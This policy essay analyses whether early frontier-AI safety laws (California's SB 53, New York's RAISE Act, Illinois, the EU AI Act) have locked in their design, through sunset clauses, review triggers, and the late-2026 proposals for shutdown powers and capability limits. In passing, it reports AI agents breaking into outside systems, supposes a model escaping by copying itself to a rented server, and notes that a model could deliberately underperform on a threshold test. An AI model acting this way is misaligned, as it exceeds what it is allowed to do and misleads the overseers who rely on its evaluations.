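Legislatures changed many of the boards and laws they renewed after sunset reviews. In a sample of 15 reviews, which Baugus and Bose call unscientific, legislatures renewed seven boards or laws with significant changes, renewed five more or less as they were, abolished two, and put off a decision on one. Texas once let its dental licensing board lapse because it had not reached a compromise that legislators wanted. Baugus and Bose think such cases are rare but frequent enough to make other agencies cooperate.

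It is less clear that the reviews improved government. A Nevada study credited the Texas reviews with saving $27 for every dollar they cost, but a separate comparison of states with and without sunset laws found no statistically significant difference in spending. Five states had repealed their sunset laws by 2010.

The USA PATRIOT Act is a better test for AI, because Congress passed it quickly in response to a new danger. In October 2001, Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. Between December 2009 and May 2011, it extended the other two sections four times, along with a related power from 2004, without significant changes.

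Congress let the three powers lapse on 1 June 2015 and restored them the next day in a law that ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They expired again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them.

The deadline helped opponents in 2015, but so did documents that Edward Snowden, a government contractor, had leaked two years earlier, which showed how much data the government was collecting. Before the leak, Congress had faced several such deadlines and changed little. An expiry date can therefore force a vote without giving legislators a reason to vote differently.

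Scholars disagree about how often expiry dates help. Gersen argues that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, since legislators can act early and then apply what they have learned when the law comes up for renewal. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, replies that expiry dates harm the political process and lack the benefits their supporters claim. She doubts in particular that they give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, accept her case for tax law but think she applies it too broadly, because whether a law should expire depends on its subject.

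For AI safety, the most important question is who gains if the law lapses. Gersen quotes Alexander Hamilton's defence of the rule that Congress may fund an army for only two years at a time, so the army loses its funding if Congress does nothing. The PATRIOT Act's expiry dates likewise limited the government. But an AI safety law mainly limits companies, so if it expires, the companies gain and the public loses a protection.

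Protections with sunset clauses do lapse. Congress limited its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons to ten years and then let it expire. A closer parallel is the federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the programme's authority expired by default.

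Legislatures can also change a law when no deadline requires it. Congress passed its first bankruptcy law in 1800, to last five years, but repealed it after three. It passed another in 1841 with no expiry date and repealed it after two years. New York rewrote its RAISE Act before the act took effect, and California is already working on a revision of SB 53.

### What the AI laws allow

California's clause is the narrowest of the three states'. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department is required to consider only three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Legislators don't have to vote on the recommendations or reply to them.

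The law also sets criteria for the definitions the department recommends. A company should be able to work out early and easily whether a definition covers it, and outsiders should be able to check. These aims are sensible, but they favour simple measures such as training compute or revenue. A definition based on what a model can do would meet them poorly, because nobody knows that before training. The department could therefore follow the criteria and keep recommending new thresholds for the existing measure.

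An earlier version of the bill went further and would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, according to the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the attorney general did nothing, the original threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed. The attorney general could not have extended the law to smaller or less advanced developers, even if they seemed dangerous, but would have had to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with them. Legislators dropped this power from the final law, so changing the definition now requires a new statute.

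New York gave its officials more power to update the rules. From 2028, the new office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year and include any updates it recommends to any part of the act. The office can also make rules to carry out the act, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. The text from the New York State Senate lets it consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as providing more information after an incident or sending frameworks to the office.

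But the office probably can't change the definition of catastrophic risk or decide how safe a framework has to be. A bill from May 2026 would give it the second power by requiring it to set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, also introduced the RAISE Act amendments, so he presumably thinks the existing rule-making power is not enough. The bill was in committee in May.

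The Illinois act requires reviews, as New York's does. From 2029 the state's emergency management agency must report every year and include any recommended updates to the act. But the act departs from New York's on rule-making. Its main sections give the agency no general power to make rules, so nearly every change would have to go through the legislature.

All three states also have clauses tied to rules written elsewhere. If a federal rule on incident reporting becomes weaker than California's or New York's, state officials must stop accepting it as equivalent. Illinois legislators considered a blunter version in a separate bill, SB 3444. According to the Illinois General Assembly's summary, the state law would have ceased to apply once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, so even a weaker federal law could have ended it.

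The state laws also require companies to explain how they use outside standards. None of these laws names a particular edition of a standard, so companies can move to newer standards without an amendment to the law.

The EU combines stronger delegated powers with slower reviews. CSIS contrasts California's abandoned clause with the EU's power to designate smaller models directly. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act gives the Commission this power for five years and renews it automatically unless Parliament or the governments oppose the renewal.

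The Commission must review the whole Act and report on it by August 2029 and every four years after that, proposing amendments if necessary. Parliament and the governments would then have to pass any amendments. The Act also directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code of practice where appropriate, but sets no timetable. Companies that sign the code must reassess their own frameworks at least once a year.

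### Numbers are easier to change than design

The clauses that can change the rules without new legislation can't do much to the four main features of the 2023–2024 design.

| Feature | What officials can change without new legislation | Who must or may recommend a bigger change |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on single models | The Commission can move the threshold or designate smaller models, but the duties still apply model by model | New York's office, Illinois's agency and the Commission; California's department only through its three definitions |
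| Duties at release | New York's office could probably require earlier reports | New York's office, Illinois's agency and the Commission |
| Focus on weapons | A revised EU code could add other risks, if companies agree to sign it | New York's office, Illinois's agency and the Commission |
| Developer as judge | New York's office can ask to see frameworks, but has no clear power to reject them; the Commission can already evaluate models itself | New York's office, Illinois's agency and the Commission |

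Legislators are more willing to let officials change a number than decide what the law is for, and courts may object if an agency makes choices that belong to an elected body. So the clauses that take effect automatically are narrow, while the broad ones produce only advice.

Reopening the basic design depends on legislators acting on the advice they receive, so a yearly report that they ignore does not make it more likely.

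### Better clauses

Legislators could improve a law by putting expiry dates on the parts that close off options and leaving the protections permanent. The three-year limit on preemption in the Great American AI Act works this way. A state could similarly make its recognition of an equivalent federal rule expire every two years, so officials would have to check whether the federal rule was still good enough.

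Legislators could also let an agency's recommendations take effect unless they vote to reject them. The US government did this to close military bases, which members of Congress had long protected because of local jobs. From 1990, an independent commission drew up a list of bases, and if the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the entire list. Congress never rejected a list, and the five rounds of closures since 1988 shut more than 350 installations.

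California could let the Department of Technology's new definitions take effect after 90 days unless legislators passed a bill to stop them. This would work well for a compute threshold but would be harder to justify for a new category of harm. Congress has used a similar procedure to close military bases, but closing a base carries out a policy Congress has already chosen, while adding political manipulation to a safety law makes new policy.

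A particular event, rather than a fixed date, could also trigger a review. The events of 2026 show how much difference this might have made in California.

| Trigger | When the review would have started |
|---|---|
| A critical safety incident as SB 53 defines it | Possibly never |
| A model gains unauthorised access to an outside system | July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach |
| A developer places a model at its highest level of hacking ability | September 2026, when OpenAI did so |
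| A developer meets its own threshold for automated AI research | November 2026, when Anthropic said it had |
| A fixed yearly date | By January 2027 |

Which event triggers a review matters more than whether the law has a trigger at all. A trigger using SB 53's definition of an incident might have missed the Hugging Face breach, while one using a wider definition would have prompted a review almost at once. The best trigger would have led to a review only about five months earlier than California's yearly schedule, but three years earlier than the EU's. Triggers are therefore most useful where regular reviews are rare.

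If a model's abilities trigger a review of the law, the review also depends on who decides that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic revised its research threshold repeatedly in 2026, and the company would have had another reason to move it if crossing it had also triggered a legal review. The statute would need its own description of the ability, and an outside evaluator or a state office should also be able to start the review.

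A review alone does nothing about a danger that has already appeared. A law could also let an agency issue a temporary rule after a trigger, such as a duty to isolate models during hacking tests. The rule would expire after 18 months unless the legislature made it permanent. Legislators could learn from the rule before deciding whether to keep it, which Gersen sees as a benefit of temporary laws. If they did nothing, the state's existing law would still apply, so the state would not lose all protection.

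### Uncertainty, lobbying and staff

Companies complain that they can't plan around rules that may change. The complaint is fairly weak in AI, because developers keep revising their own frameworks. Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the auditors Illinois needs. If an audit firm needs more than three years to earn back what it spends on training staff, it will lose money under a law that expires after three years, unless the legislature renews the law. Some firms would therefore stay out of the market. That would leave fewer people with a stake in the old design, but it would also leave the state with fewer and perhaps worse auditors.

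*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can still influence behaviour after it expires, if that behaviour doesn't depend on enforcement. AI developers might keep publishing frameworks out of habit or because customers expect them. This is plausible because they wrote their first ones voluntarily, but they would be free to drop the expensive parts.

Lobbying is a more serious objection to expiry dates. Each renewal gives interest groups another chance to weaken the law, and gives legislators another chance to seek donations from them. Baugus and Bose began their study expecting this to be the main purpose of state sunset reviews, but found less support for it than they expected. They treated an unusually partisan review committee and the participation of legislative leaders as signs of a system that invites favours, and only one of the 25 states with enough information had both. But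 these signs are indirect, and most reviews concerned bodies such as massage therapy boards. AI developers have far more money at stake, and their lobbyists have already helped to remove audit requirements from two state bills. An expiry date would make their work easier, because they could end a duty by blocking a majority for renewal instead of assembling one to weaken it.

Every kind of review also needs capable staff. Baugus and Bose estimate that a state sunset review takes between several hundred and several thousand hours of work, and the agencies they studied were changing more slowly than AI models. SB 53 divides the work among three offices. The Office of Emergency Services reports on incidents, the attorney general reports on whistleblower complaints, and the Department of Technology recommends new definitions. All three reports are due at the start of January 2027, so the department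 may have to write its first recommendations without seeing the other two. The Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with other state agencies but doesn't have to, and the law restricts access to the companies' confidential summaries about internal use.

New York's arrangement looks better. The office that receives the incident reports and confidential summaries also recommends changes to the act. Large developers pay its operating costs, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget for technical staff. Illinois also charges developers for the administration of its act, but SB 53 includes no such fee.

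## Has codification already narrowed the options?

In November 2026, six weeks before recommendations from the first review required by SB 53 were due, a California state agency proposed powers that the law leaves out, including binding safety standards, emergency shutdown and a limit on using AI to build more capable AI. Such an early proposal counts against the view that the law's design has narrowed the options, although that view gets some support from the initial omission of these powers from all three state laws.

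### What fell away

American politicians discussed a wider range of rules before the frameworks existed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September, the month Anthropic published its first policy, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut it down.

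None of these ideas had become binding law by the end of 2025. Congress had not voted on licensing, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and New York had dropped its proposed ban on releasing high-risk models. The laws that did pass mainly required a safety framework, which the largest developers already wrote, and later bills in other states started from California's text.

Liability also dropped off the agenda. A commentary in Tech Policy Press criticized the 2025 California report for hardly considering whether AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. The report came out more than halfway through the legislative year with Newsom's endorsement. The commentary predicted that liability bills would stall until at least 2026 because legislators had no guidance on them.

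This suggests how an early design could narrow the options without anyone rejecting the alternatives. A bill based on existing company practice comes with definitions, expert supporters and companies that can't easily call it unworkable. Supporters of a licensing bill have to produce all of that from scratch. After SB 53, legislators elsewhere argued about reporting deadlines and audits, but hardly at all about who should set the thresholds. If the narrowing happened this way, it would be hard to detect, because there is no record of bills that were never drafted.

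### Design or politics?

It is much less clear that the early design caused the stricter measures to fail. SB 1047 combined a safety framework with the shutdown requirement and the limit on releases, so legislators evidently saw no need to choose between them. Newsom vetoed the whole bill. CalMatters reported that he thought it would curtail innovation, and that he formed his expert group at the same time. California had no framework law in 2024, so he cannot have vetoed the bill to avoid replacing one.

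Opponents of regulation also had a lot of money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. President Trump was also hostile to regulation. Neither the fund nor the president needed a safety framework as a reason to oppose licensing.

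The early design could still have done harm by giving politicians something milder to sign. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but as an invented example, suppose a governor has a 30% chance of signing a strict bill when it is the only one available. If a mild bill is also available, the chances are 10% for the strict bill and 80% for the mild one. The mild bill then cuts the chance of a strict law by two-thirds but raises the chance of getting any law from 30% to 90%.

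Nobody had offered Newsom a mild framework bill when he vetoed SB 1047, though he may have expected his experts to recommend one. The strict measures therefore probably failed mainly because of lobbying and opposition from elected executives, while the early frameworks better explain the rules that replaced them.

### California reopens its law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

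OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify. A model that escaped and copied itself to a rented server might not, because it could do so without breaking into anything or taking confidential information.

Newsom went further on 18 September. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the governor gave two agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. He asked them how to require outside safety evaluators, independent checks of companies' frameworks, and company reports of incidents like the summer's break-ins. He also asked how to require a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch"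 creation* pointed out that the order itself did not make anyone build one.

The 85-page report came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the state's emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed licensed private regulators. The table draws on the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

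| | SB 53 now | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | Each developer | The state sets a baseline for all AI developers |
| Testing | Each developer decides, and explains how it uses outside evaluators | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Deadline for reporting most critical incidents | 15 days | 48 hours, with more kinds of incident covered |
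| Emergency shutdown | No rule | Developers must show that they can do it, and the state can order it |
| AI that builds AI | No specific rule | Developers disclose how much computing power they use for it, and the state can cap it |

The revived shutdown power is stronger than the one in SB 1047 because it would let officials order an immediate shutdown themselves if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

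The cap on recursive self-improvement is weaker than some of its supporters suggested. One supporter called it a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But AI Special Session, a campaign group that wants an immediate cap, quotes this line from the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately". The state would hold the power to impose one in reserve until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe.

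All of these are still proposals. In *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, Wolffe (2026) reported on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report. Newsom planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could begin preparing. He did not name the four legislators, but Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney had proposed state safety standards and mandatory evaluations. McNerney's SB 813 had lost its standards commission only months before.

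Newsom leaves office in January, and much will depend on his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. The pledge is clear, but Newsom's own position changed a lot in two years, and Becerra's could too.

Some of the people who helped create the first design responded favorably to the new recommendations. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, urged the state to put them into law. Anthropic's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, welcomed the attention to independent evaluation. Companies can still praise a report and then fight over the details of a bill, so their support will not really be tested until 2027.

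A different design was also under discussion before the break-ins. In January 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for less than three weeks, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analysed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent AI safety commission. The commission would have regulated "frontier AI companies", which the measure defined by their research activity and scale.

### Congress goes back to licensing

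Federal bills have changed in the same direction. In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

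Three bills from late 2026 would not override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would revive the 2023 idea of licensing by requiring approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Liability is also back on the agenda, because the draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders.

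The third bill is a revised FRONTIER Act. The July version kept California's compute threshold and much of its wording. By December its sponsor, Lori Trahan, had added the power to block models, but not binding safety standards. This is good evidence that legislators can start from the early text and quickly go beyond it.

It is unclear whether any of the three can pass. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until Congress or a state enacts something similar, the evidence shows only that people can propose a different design.

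### Does disclosure lead to better laws?

Supporters of SB 53 can say they expected this. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues defend the law in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

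Singer and Cuéllar are judging an approach they helped to design, since both also worked on the 2025 California report. In its first year, the law contributed little of the evidence that changed politicians' minds. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach itself, and Constantin reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. A disclosure law produces evidence only about what it makes companies disclose, so if legislators misjudge where the danger will arise, the law may produce little evidence of their mistake.

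The law did make the gap easier to describe. SB 53 already defined a critical incident, so OpenAI and state officials could argue about how to widen the definition instead of first arguing about whether companies should report incidents at all. The state's first summary of incident reports, due in January 2027, will be a fairer test of how much the law reveals.

Singer and colleagues also see a risk of path dependence in how the law is implemented. They expect California's approach to be shaped "for years to come" by its first choices about which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. Even if the legislature amended SB 53 next year, the routines based on those choices could remain in place.

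### Was it too soon to regulate?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) argued that advocates of AI safety rules tried to do too much too early, because their first proposals imposed immediate, visible burdens in return for protection against dangers that had not yet appeared. Warnings about AI-designed pathogens led some politicians to expect trouble sooner than the evidence justified, which damaged the credibility of the people who had issued the warnings. SB 1047 failed and left behind an organised opposition. Leicht would have put more effort into public bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which build expertise and provoke less opposition.

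Leicht's later argument is about technology. *A Moving Target*, written in July 2025 just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, uses the EU as an example. Legislators there first targeted particular applications, then added rules, based on training compute, for general-purpose models. Developers then began to get better results by giving models more time to reason, and officials had to adjust again through the code of practice.

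Leicht considers two ways out. Legislators could write rules that work for any kind of AI, such as whistleblower protections, but he thinks these are too modest for the size of the problem. Or they could write conditional rules, which take effect when a model reaches some threshold. Companies can't tell when a vague threshold has been reached, but if the threshold is a specific test, a developer can train its model to get the right score, or the model can deliberately do badly. Politicians also get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years. Leicht concludes that comprehensive regulation is premature and "could calcify misguided barriers".

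This is a serious objection to writing the 2023 thresholds into a statute, but a weaker one to SB 53, which lets developers replace their tests. Leicht supported transparency rules, safety protocols and outside evaluations, and opposed the moratorium. By his reasoning, a legislature that is still learning should pass something like a light disclosure law.

Leicht's political forecast has been less accurate. He expected the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective next time, because they now knew each other and had their arguments ready. But Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future, the $100 million fund, received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favoured safety rules had become a major force. The vetoed bill was also of some use, since Newsom returned to its ideas when he needed something stronger. Leicht could fairly reply that the break-ins changed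 the politics, and that he had recommended waiting until the danger was easier to see.

### A limit on ability itself

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far their models could exceed human ability, an approach different from both the frameworks and licensing. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past the limit, and the companies would then move to a higher one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

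Like METR's 2023 idea, the proposal would have a company stop at a threshold until its protections are good enough. But the threshold would be the same for every company, and it would measure general ability rather than how much a model could help with particular weapons. It could also apply long before release, because a developer can measure an unfinished model.

The hard part is choosing the measure. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

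(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

Suppose a model reads a four-word sentence and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is (2 × 4 × 4 × 8)^(1/4) = 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He said developers could easily game it, for example by retraining a model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other skills intact. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

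By 2022, even fairly small language models could beat people at predicting the next word, though they were far worse than people at research. A regulator would therefore need something other than a comparison with human scores to decide which perplexity score corresponds to a dangerous lead over humans.

If a legislature wrote perplexity into law now, it would repeat the mistake that critics fear it made with the first frameworks, this time with a measure that drew serious objections within a week. The SAFE AI Act handles this better. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Companies and officials could then change the measure without amending the statute.

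### Does change count if it takes a crisis?

California reopened its law only after AI agents had attacked real organisations. American drug law also changed in response to harm, over a much longer period. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 punished false labels but let companies sell medicines without first showing they were safe. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it mainly because its maker had called it an "elixir", which implied it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required evidence that a drug worked.

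A law about honest labelling did not stop Congress from requiring proof that drugs were safe, but that requirement came 32 years later, after a mass poisoning. California proposed binding standards less than eleven months after its disclosure law took effect, following break-ins that are not known to have killed anyone. That is fast by comparison, though the 32 years is the time Congress took to pass a law, not just propose one.

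A crisis mainly changes how badly politicians want a new rule, not how hard it is to replace the old one. If a fairly mild crisis is enough to get a rule replaced, the rule was probably not very hard to replace. By that standard, California's law looks flexible.

This kind of flexibility works poorly for dangers that never produce a crisis. The headline proposals in California include nothing on political manipulation or harm that builds up slowly. They do cover automated AI research, even though the break-ins were about hacking, so a crisis can also let officials address other worries. But those worries already had well-known advocates, and a danger with neither a crisis nor advocates could go unregulated for a long time.

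### Replacing the design or adding to it

The published recommendations build on SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405, and the official summary does not propose abolishing company frameworks. This is formally layering, but it could come close to replacement in practice if the state's standards are strict enough.

Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing a model if it helps more than 40% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. If the state sets the limit at 25%, the company could not legally release a model that helps 30% of them, even though its own framework allows it. If the state sets the limit at 50%, the company's framework still forbids releasing a model that helps 45%, but the company could raise its own limit to 50% as long as it published the change and a justification.

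If companies did this, their frameworks would settle at the state's minimum, so it would matter how the state chose that number. If officials copied it from existing frameworks, they would make the companies' judgement compulsory. With their own experts, they could choose a stricter number, which would leave much less to the developer's judgement while keeping its framework in place.

### The four features

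The table applies the three-part test for lock-in to each feature of the 2023–2024 design, as the law stood in early December 2026.

| Feature | Is a better option known? | Did the early design create switching costs? | Do those costs explain why the law hasn't changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on single models | Probably: cover the company as well | Small in the states, larger in the EU | No; lobbying is a likelier obstacle |
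| Duties at release | Yes: require safeguards from the start of training | Small in the states; large in the EU, but mostly from other choices | No in the states; too early to tell in the EU |
| Focus on weapons | Yes for automated AI research; disputed for manipulation | Some, in agencies' expertise and the evidence they collect | No; political disagreement and free speech law matter more |
| Developer as judge | Plausibly: let the state set the standards, though no state has tried it | Small so far | No; lobbying and a lack of public expertise matter more |

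No feature clearly meets all three conditions. The EU's release rule comes closest, because a better option exists and Article 2 of the AI Act would be difficult to change. But the exemption for testing comes more from European product-safety law than from any AI company's framework, so if it proves impossible to change, the lock-in will have a different origin.

The focus on weapons is more likely to become hard to change later, as agencies build expertise and evidence on little else. The November proposals would only partly correct it.

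The developer's role as judge faces the most direct challenge, and it is also the role states are least prepared to fill. States would have been short of experts under any design. But if companies keep doing most of the testing, their staff will gain experience that officials don't, and it will get harder for a state to take over. States and companies are also competing for such people. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, while Dean Ball has gone to OpenAI.
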